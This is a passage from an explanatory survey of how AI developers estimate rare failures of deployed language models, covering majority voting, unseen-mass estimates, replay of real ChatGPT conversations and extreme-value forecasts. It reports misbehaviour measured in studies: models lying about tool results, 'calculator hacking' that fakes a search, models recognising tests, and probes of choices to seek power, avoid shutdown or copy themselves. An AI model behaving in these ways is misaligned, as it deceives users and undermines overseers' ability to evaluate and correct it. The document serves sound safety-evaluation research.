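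Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes a fixed number of responses and returns the most common answer. Voting removes most occasional errors, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, but on a prompt that fails 60% of the time, 25 votes raise the error rate to 85%. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, its chance of beating the right one approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. Voting avoids the problem of many safe wordings because it counts all responses with the same final answer together. This works for an answer such as a dose, but essays and agents' actions must first be sorted into groups.

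*Odds Law* (2026) gives the limit when there are two possible answers. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of situations in which a single vote is wrong more than half the time. For models B and C, that share is zero. For model A it is one in 10,000, so even a million votes per query would not lower its failure rate. For model E it is one in 6,000, which is higher than its failure rate without voting.

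More votes can therefore raise accuracy at first and then lower it, as *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows for mixtures of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half of its questions and 40% of the time on the others. Its overall accuracy is 62.5% with one response and about 64.6% with a vote of three, but it then falls toward 50% as the number of votes grows. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems it tested with small models, and that two checks that take little compute could not prevent the loss.

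Retrying with an outside check is different because it can select a right answer even when the model is more likely to give a wrong one. If a calculator rejects every wrong dose and the app tries up to ten times, a 60% error rate falls to 0.6%. But if the model always gives the wrong dose, all ten tries fail.

Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

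Sharpening also makes the remaining failures look more trustworthy. Suppose a hundred parents send model E the same failing question. With one sampled response each, about 60 get the wrong dose and 40 the right one, so two parents who compare answers have a 48% chance of noticing a difference. With 25 votes per question, about 85 get the wrong dose and the chance falls to 26%. With repeatable greedy decoding, all 100 get the same wrong dose, so comparing answers can't reveal the problem.

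Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a similar effect when models reason before answering. In all ten comparisons, across 74,944 samples, turning on reasoning made two independent wrong answers more likely to match. Agreement between samples is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if errors were scattered.

Heavy sharpening also strengthens the case for testing new prompts instead of repeating old ones, since repeats will mostly return the same answers.

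## How deployment queries differ from evaluation sets

Testers can write new prompts, have a model generate them, or take them from real traffic. Written and generated sets contain far fewer queries than a deployment receives, usually have too high a proportion of harmful or tidy ones, and lack the kinds of query that nobody thought to write.

The first painkiller model, which fails when parents give a weight in stones, illustrates all three gaps. Stones appear in one real query in 10,000, so a random sample of 1,000 real queries has only about a 10% chance of including one. A larger sample would close this gap in size. A tester who writes 1,000 questions and uses stones in 50 of them will find the failure but measure a failure rate of 5%, which is 500 times too high. The tester can correct this gap in proportions by reweighting if they know how often people use stones. A tester who has never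 heard of stones will not find this failure, however many questions they write.

### Harmful and tidy prompts

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives failure rates on these prompts and in real ChatGPT traffic. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates for four of the paper's categories.

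| Type of failure | Challenging Prompts | Real traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,200 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% | – |

The ratios vary too much for a single factor to convert one rate into the other. In the last row, the test found no failures of a type that occurred about once in 9,000 real responses.

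Developers have good reason to over-represent dangerous situations in evaluation sets. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 messages would have about a 10% chance of including one, but 3 billion messages a day would include 300,000.

Artificial prompts also tend to be too tidy. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries to a Danish search assistant with questions that a model wrote in a conversational style. Only 21.0% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 8.8% were single words, while none of these model-written questions was a single word. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, the median length of customers' text was 19 words for real customers and 111 for simulated ones. The simulated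 conversations had a median of six user turns, compared with three in the real ones. But the simulator stopped at eight turns, so it missed the roughly one in twenty real conversations that reached ten.

Deployment queries also differ from evaluation sets in subject matter. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while real users want a broader range of knowledge that they can apply.

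### Long tails and the Good–Turing estimate

A query distribution has a long tail when many rare kinds of query together make up a large share of the traffic. No practical sample will include them all, but a sample can show roughly how much it has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

U ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of logged queries and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. U is the unseen mass, the probability that the next query will be of a kind that isn't in the log. If 600 of 1,000 logged queries are of a kind seen once, about 60% of future traffic is of kinds not yet seen.

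To see why, take one query out of the log at random and pretend that it has just arrived. It is new to the other 999 only if its kind appears once in the log, which is true of 600 queries in 1,000. More formally, a kind with probability q appears exactly once in n queries with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

E[f₁ / n] = Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

which is exactly the expected unseen mass after n − 1 queries.

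*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the estimate's error. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 queries and about 1.6 points for 100,000. The guarantee holds for every possible distribution, so the error is usually smaller.

The estimate requires independent queries, which chat logs don't fully provide. If someone asks five questions about the same obscure medicine, that kind of query no longer counts as seen once, even if no other user ever mentions it. The estimate will then be too low for traffic from other people. Sampling one message per conversation reduces the problem. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1.1 million conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT*.

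### What counts as a kind of query

The estimate depends heavily on how the tester groups queries. If only identical texts count as the same kind, nearly every long query is unique and the unseen mass is close to 100%. If the tester instead uses the 24 topics into which Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages, the unseen mass would be close to zero, because even a topic as rare as data analysis, at 0.4% of messages, would appear about four times in 1,000.

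Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect on data from wearable motion sensors. They grouped recordings by activity into 14 kinds, then also by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement into 78. The share of the data in poorly represented kinds rose with each refinement. With the finest grouping, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. These figures include kinds that appeared between one and four times, so they don't measure unseen mass alone.

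Grouping can also be too fine. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the number of kinds seen once, which makes the estimate an upper bound.

A kind of prompt is ideal for safety testing if the model fails about equally often on every prompt of that kind. "Questions about a child's dose" is too broad for the first painkiller model, because a log could contain thousands of them without one that uses stones. Even rewordings of a single request can be too broad a group, because p(x) can differ greatly among them. Testers can't know the ideal grouping before they find the failures, so they should report the estimate for several groupings.

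A large unseen mass doesn't imply a high failure rate. If the model fails at a rate of r₁ on the kinds in the log and r₂ on all others, the overall rate is

r = (1 − U)r₁ + U·r₂

With U at 60%, a model that never fails on the kinds of query in the log and fails once in 1,000 times on the others has an overall failure rate of 0.06%. A hand-written test gives no information about r₂ for kinds its writers didn't think of. A random sample of real queries does, because the rare kinds it includes represent the rare kinds it misses. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean responses to random queries put r below 0.3%, however the tester groups the queries and however large U is. This is the main statistical argument for testing on real conversations.

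### What chat logs show about real use

Few outsiders can see real conversations, so researchers have built public collections. The best known, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), contains about a million conversations in 68 languages, collected from 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their conversations. Their messages averaged 296 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,609, so a few were very long. Most conversations had a single user turn, but 3.7% had more than ten.

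OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user messages as toxic. It flagged at most 0.53% of the prompts in each of three collections that people or models had written to train chatbots. Artificial collections can therefore contain too few harmful prompts as well as too many, depending on their purpose. The share of toxic messages in WildChat is uncertain, because a second tool flagged 8.12% and only 3.73% were flagged by both.

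Zhao and colleagues also found that many jailbreak prompts were exact copies of text circulating online. 531 users sent one such prompt a total of 2,337 times. Such copying is another reason not to treat real queries as independent.

WildChat's volunteers may not resemble ordinary users, and its conversations are now old. The dataset has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, according to *Search Arena* (2025). *ShareChat* (2025) contains about 143,000 conversations from five platforms, averaging 4.6 turns compared with about 2.5 in the original WildChat.

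Company data cover far more people, but the usage they record changes quickly. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Messages that involved images or other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike after OpenAI released a new image generator. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a further rise to 7.8% after the release of another image tool in April 2026. A test set that matched the traffic in one summer would have had the wrong mix of requests by the next summer.

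Individual users' queries also change over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their full histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. Between each person's first three active months and last three, typically 20 months apart, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that within six months of joining, people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried.

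Broad topics also hide local uses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to group the conversations without fixed categories. Questions about earning money online made up 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan, and religious questions formed their own groups in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's 24 topics don't include a separate category for either. The participants were people who do paid online tasks, so these percentages don't describe whole countries, but a test can still cover all 24 topics and omit common uses.

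### Replaying conversations before a release

In June 2026, OpenAI described deployment simulation, a way to test an unreleased model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, delete everything after each message in its conversation, and have the candidate model write the next response. An automated audit searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Automated graders then count the known kinds. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

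The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files.

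For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about a tool's results. They registered the forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the real outcomes on 21 April, so even the revised forecasts were made without knowledge of them. The tests on the earlier models were retrospective.

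### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases after GPT-5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
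|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low and predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

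Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts on the nine kinds of disallowed content that both cover. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. In three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong, neither model had given any extremist responses in the test, so it predicted no change. The simulation's lead is much narrower when small changes are included, with 20 of 27 predictions correct compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts.

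The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's actual rates from Challenging Prompts using the relationship between test results and real traffic for earlier models. The simulation came closer than this forecast to the actual rates in six of the nine categories, and its average advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat the result as confirmed because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

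A simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2, had a slightly better average score over all 20 categories than the simulation. That average depends heavily on two common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation did much better on lying about tools and much worse on false facts, and it would have had the better average if false facts were left out. It was also closer on eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The simulation is useful for spotting large changes, but a developer shouldn't rely on any single rate it predicts.

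The researchers also separated errors caused by the simulation software from errors caused by using older conversations. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so any difference from its actual rates had to come from the software. They then compared this with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of the older conversations. The largest errors came mostly from the software. Without the software error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They think the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that serves users. They have since fixed that difference.

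### New misbehaviour and awareness of being tested

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the study. Their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have found it before the release, even though nobody had written a test for it. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

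The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new types of behaviour. The researchers assume that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. If so, and if there are at most ten new types to find, they can be 95% confident that no new type occurred more often than about once in 35,000 responses.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, which included coding tasks and mathematics problems, the figure was at least 98.9%. Many of those tests have obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

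In 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 also mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. Replay is therefore much better evidence about ordinary behaviour than a test the model recognises, particularly for models that behave differently when they suspect a simulation.

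### Replaying the work of coding agents

Sessions with coding agents are harder to replay because the agents read files, run commands and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with the company's Codex agent.

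To make the invented responses realistic, the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without these extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

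A better judge might still have noticed differences. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones, which is stronger evidence that the simulation works. The replay predicted that GPT-5.5, then unreleased, would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't replay private conversations, so the researchers tested whether they could use WildChat conversations instead. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last response in 100,000 of them. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

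In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Such predictions can distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but are too imprecise to detect a doubling. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations predate the behaviour.

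Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents and tools than for the others. This is hard to reconcile with an average factor of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, since those six categories make up most of that group. The two figures probably come from different ways of averaging the errors. WildChat contains little agentic work, so it is a poor guide to failures in that kind of use.

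Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes situations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They suggest that ordinary failures, such as false statements, may largely determine both rankings. If so, the agreement provides little information about rare and dangerous behaviour.

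### What one response per conversation can show

Deployment simulation samples one response per conversation. This is enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but not to tell whether a failure came from a prompt that often causes failures or from an unlikely sample.

Resampling the conversations that produced failures would help show whether those failures came from rare prompts or rare samples. At a rate of 15.9 failures in 100,000 responses, a replay of 200,000 conversations would produce about 32 failures. Drawing 100 more responses to each of those 32 conversations would add only 3,200 responses, or 1.6% of the original number. Nearly all the new responses would fail if the failures were purely input-rare, but probably none or one would if every conversation carried the same small risk. A person would still need to check some of the failures.

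Grader errors also affect what the accuracy figures mean. The forecast and the outcome both depend on the same graders, so if the graders wrongly flagged ten harmless responses in every 100,000, those mistakes would appear in both. The forecast could then match the outcome perfectly even if the model never failed.

The number of conversations limits how rare a failure the method can find. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 3 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 15,000 times daily. A million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million responses. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to choose conversations, while other methods extrapolate from the failures that do appear.

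### Old conversations and new users

In a replay, the candidate model continues a conversation that an older model partly wrote. In deployment, it would have written the earlier responses itself, and the user could have replied differently. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary tests, and replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own changed the rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. These are successive models in one series, used for similar purposes, so the effect could be much larger for a model that can do things its predecessor couldn't.

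Users will also bring new requests. A replay of ChatGPT conversations from just before the image generator's release would have contained few of the requests that followed it. Rates change even when the model stays the same. In the median category, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although system prompt changes may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

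Attackers' prompts are the hardest to anticipate by replaying old traffic. Old traffic contains the jailbreak prompts that people used against the previous model, but after a release, attackers will look for prompts that work on the new model and share them, as they did while WildChat was being collected.

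## Forecasting failures in larger deployments

Replaying conversations can measure only failures common enough to appear among the replays. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast rarer failures from near misses. A prompt that fails once in a thousand samples will almost certainly pass a test that samples it once, but its failure probability, p(x), is still far higher than that of a prompt that fails once in a billion. The researchers estimate p(x) for every prompt in an evaluation set, then use the highest values to predict how high p(x) will be for the worst prompts in a much larger deployment.

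They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among the n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each query:

1 − Πᵢ (1 − p(xᵢ))

The table gives typical values for 100,000 queries to models A, B and C, which all have an overall failure rate of one in 10,000.

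| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it fails | Always, on one prompt in 10,000 | Once in 10,000 samples, on every prompt | 1% of the time, on 1% of prompts |
| Worst-query risk | 100% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Behaviour frequency above a threshold of 50% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.995% |

Worst-query risk and behaviour frequency detect input-rare failures. Aggregate risk includes both input-rare and sampling-rare failures and can't separate them on its own. If aggregate risk is high and worst-query risk is low, the failures are sampling-rare. Wu and Hilton had also estimated behaviour frequency, which was the same as the overall failure rate in their models, which ran at temperature zero.

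### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

The forecast depends on a quantity called Q(n), the level of p(x) that one query in n reaches or exceeds. To estimate it, the researchers convert each p(x) into a score

ψ = −log(−log p(x))

which rises with p(x) and has no upper or lower limit. They take the ten highest scores among the m evaluated prompts. The i-th highest is assigned a share of about i/(m + 1), the estimated fraction of all queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line

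log(share) = aψ + b

and extend it to a share of 1/n. Since a is negative, the line implies that −log Q(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), which is a power law that shrinks as n grows.

Suppose that the top 1% of prompts have a p(x) of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have a p(x) of at least 0.001. Between these two thresholds, −log₁₀ p(x) falls from 4 to 3, a 25% drop. The forecast assumes that it will fall by another 25% with each further tenfold increase in queries.

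| Share of prompts at or above this level | −log₁₀ p(x) | p(x) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.001 | measured |
| 0.01% | 2.25 | 0.0056 | forecast |
| 0.001% | 1.69 | 0.02 | forecast |
| One in a billion | 0.53 | 0.29 | forecast |

An evaluation of 1,000 such prompts with one response each would probably find no failures. The forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one with about a 2% chance of failing. Taking logarithms twice keeps the forecast below 100%. If p(x) itself continued to rise tenfold at each step, it would reach 1 at one prompt in a million and then exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

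Even a perfect line would not give the exact worst-query risk, because the highest p(x) in a deployment depends on which queries arrive. There is about a 37% chance that none of n queries has a p(x) of at least Q(n).

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem states that if the largest of n independent draws settles into a stable shape as n grows, after suitable rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel, the chance of exceeding a high score ψ is

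1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

where μ and β set the location and spread. Each fixed step up in score therefore cuts the share of prompts above it by the same factor, which makes the logarithm of the share a straight line.

Anthropic argues for the Gumbel family in particular by analogy. When developers train models for longer, the average of −log p on new text tends to fall as a power law, and taking the best of more queries is also a kind of optimisation. This is suggestive but doesn't prove much. The theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because the distribution of the largest of many draws from a bell curve also approaches a Gumbel, even though the logarithm of a bell curve's tail bends steadily downwards. The researchers' baseline, called log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the scores. It is also compatible with the theorem, so only tests can show which method forecasts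 better.

### Tests on dangerous information and misaligned choices

For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that complies with harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers removed queries that already contained a key part of the answer. They usually defined p(x) as the probability that the model would respond with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one key word within that sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions before alignment training.

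The researchers also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and combined them with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here p(x) is the probability of choosing the misaligned option. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

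| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line did better than the baseline in every row, and by far the most on behaviour frequency, where a moderate error in the height of the tail becomes a very large error in how often queries cross a threshold. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the line underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous information 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

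An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Across all the settings, 72% of the worst-query forecasts for dangerous information were within one order of magnitude of the truth. For the average to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method usually works fairly well on these forecasts but sometimes fails badly. Anthropic's public summary gives only a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

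On the misaligned choices, the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.05 on the ordinary probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller (0.14 compared with 0.18) on questions for which no evaluated system prompt had made the misaligned option more likely than not, which is where a forecast would be most useful. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the forecasts were slightly worse than the baseline on the ordinary scale (0.07 compared with 0.06) and slightly better on the logarithmic one. The researchers also acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are weak evidence about what a model would do in open-ended work.

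A red team can use the same forecasts to decide which model should write its prompts. A fixed budget might buy 50,000 queries from a cheaper model or 5,000 from a better one. The forecasts correctly identified the model that would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

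### High total risk without a risky query

In the tests on dangerous information, aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high p(x), because small risks add up over hundreds of thousands of queries. In such cases, a developer who looked only for prompts that reliably break the model would not find any.

To forecast aggregate risk, the researchers simulate deployments by drawing queries at random. They use the measured p(x) for most queries and extrapolate along the line for any that rank above all the evaluated ones. Extrapolation adds most when a few unseen prompts could account for much of the risk. It hardly matters when the risk is spread evenly over the traffic, as in model B, because the average p(x) of a hundred evaluated prompts already gives the expected number of failures.

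### Target sentences and the cost of sampling

The probability of one fixed sentence is only a proxy for the probability of a harmful response. It misses most of the ways a model can fail, because a response can give the same information in a different order or in different words. Angell and colleagues criticise the use of this proxy and suggest forecasting from their estimates of p(x), which cover any response that a judge classifies as harmful.

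In a smaller check, the Anthropic researchers sampled at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of about 3 for assuming that the highest value in the evaluation set would stay the highest. When the evaluation set had no p(x) above 50% but the deployment did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

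These results are encouraging because the line also worked for a more realistic measure. But the test was easier, since it extrapolated at most a hundredfold and 100 responses can't reliably detect a p(x) much below 1%. A key word can also appear in a warning or a refusal.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, but a tester could stop early on prompts that look safe, because only the ten highest scores affect the line. Estimating p(x) with less compute would also help. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model's token scores with those of a copy whose refusals have been disabled. They measure how often the blend complies when the copy has a large share, then extrapolate to the original model alone. On one small model, this identified prompts with rare failures as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. A deployment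 forecast that used this method would rely on two extrapolations, one across blends of the models and one across prompts.

Pernice and Aranguri also remark that Anthropic's power law may reflect differences among the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's responses in one situation. That seems right, so a line fitted to one collection of prompts may not apply to another.

### When the highest scores are a poor guide

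For their tests, Anthropic's researchers drew the evaluation and deployment queries at random from the same collection. In real deployments, the queries may differ from those used in evaluation, because users' requests change and attackers adapt to each new model. The researchers left such shifts for later work.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that two query distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures of difference and still have very different worst queries once the deployment is large enough. For example, if a new kind of query makes up two in every billion, it will hardly affect any overall statistic, but a deployment of a billion queries has an 86% chance of including at least one.

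The forecast can also fail when the distribution stays the same, if the sample misses a rare kind of prompt. An evaluation of 1,000 queries to the first painkiller model would probably miss the one query in 10,000 that gives a weight in stones and always fails. Suppose that among the other queries, the top 1% have a p(x) of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have at least one in 100,000. The line would then forecast a worst-query risk of about 0.13% for a million queries, but about a hundred of them would fail every time. No method that uses only the scores of ordinary queries could predict this.

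Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real prompts too. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and defined p(x) as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For each of the 11 models they tested, the typical forecast from 44 evaluated prompts was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no clear trend with model size. These factors exaggerate the usual error, because they come from each model's worst case and an unusually small evaluation set.

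Larger samples changed the direction of the error. When they forecast the highest of 50,000 scores from 5,000, the average forecast was too high for four of five measures, including response length and the offensive-word measure. The average forecast for the offensive-word measure had been too low with 1,000 evaluated prompts. They suspect that several of these scores level off near a maximum while the line used to forecast them keeps rising.

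The method is also biased towards overestimates, even when the true tail is perfectly straight. It assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a share of about one in 1,000, but by chance that score is often much rarer, which tilts the line upwards. This probably helps explain why Anthropic's forecasts were too high more often than too low. A different rule for assigning the shares can remove the bias, but not the random error from fitting a line to only ten points.

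Anthropic's tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean generating and scoring them. ChatGPT's 3 billion messages a day are 3 million times as many as a 1,000-prompt evaluation, so the successful tests are weak evidence about forecasts at that scale. The researchers still expect the method to work for larger deployments, since each tenfold increase in queries extends the line only slightly.

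### Changing the model or the measurement

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the line predicts their failures better. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation part and a larger deployment part, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. In their main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks that were usually absent from the evaluation part. Their method cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on new passwords, while ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut it less than sixfold. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely.

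Training for predictability alone can make a model less safe. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks changes that would raise a prompt's risk. In the first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, both this method and ordinary safety training damaged the models so badly that their replies were mostly asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error about threefold. The approach is promising, but the researchers tested it only on the kinds of prompts used in training, so a kind left out of training could still make the forecast badly wrong.

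*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures rare failures without assuming a straight line. The researchers generate artificial prompts from random numbers, then repeatedly select and vary those that produce the most extreme responses, much as Parulekar and Liu do with a model's internal activity. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce excessively long responses. The method needs no access to a model's internals. But it uses greedy decoding, so it covers only input-rare failures, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often these failures occur in real use.

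Replayed conversations, by contrast, use real prompts but don't show the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues say that developers still need traditional evaluations to find these. A developer could also estimate p(x) for replayed conversations and extend a line from the highest values, so that the forecast at least starts from real traffic. Anthropic suggests tracking the highest p(x) as queries arrive after release and updating the forecast. This would shorten the extrapolation and could reveal a new kind of dangerous prompt before it caused a failure, provided its p(x) was not already close to 1 when it first arrived.

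## Conversations in which a model's own outputs become unusual inputs

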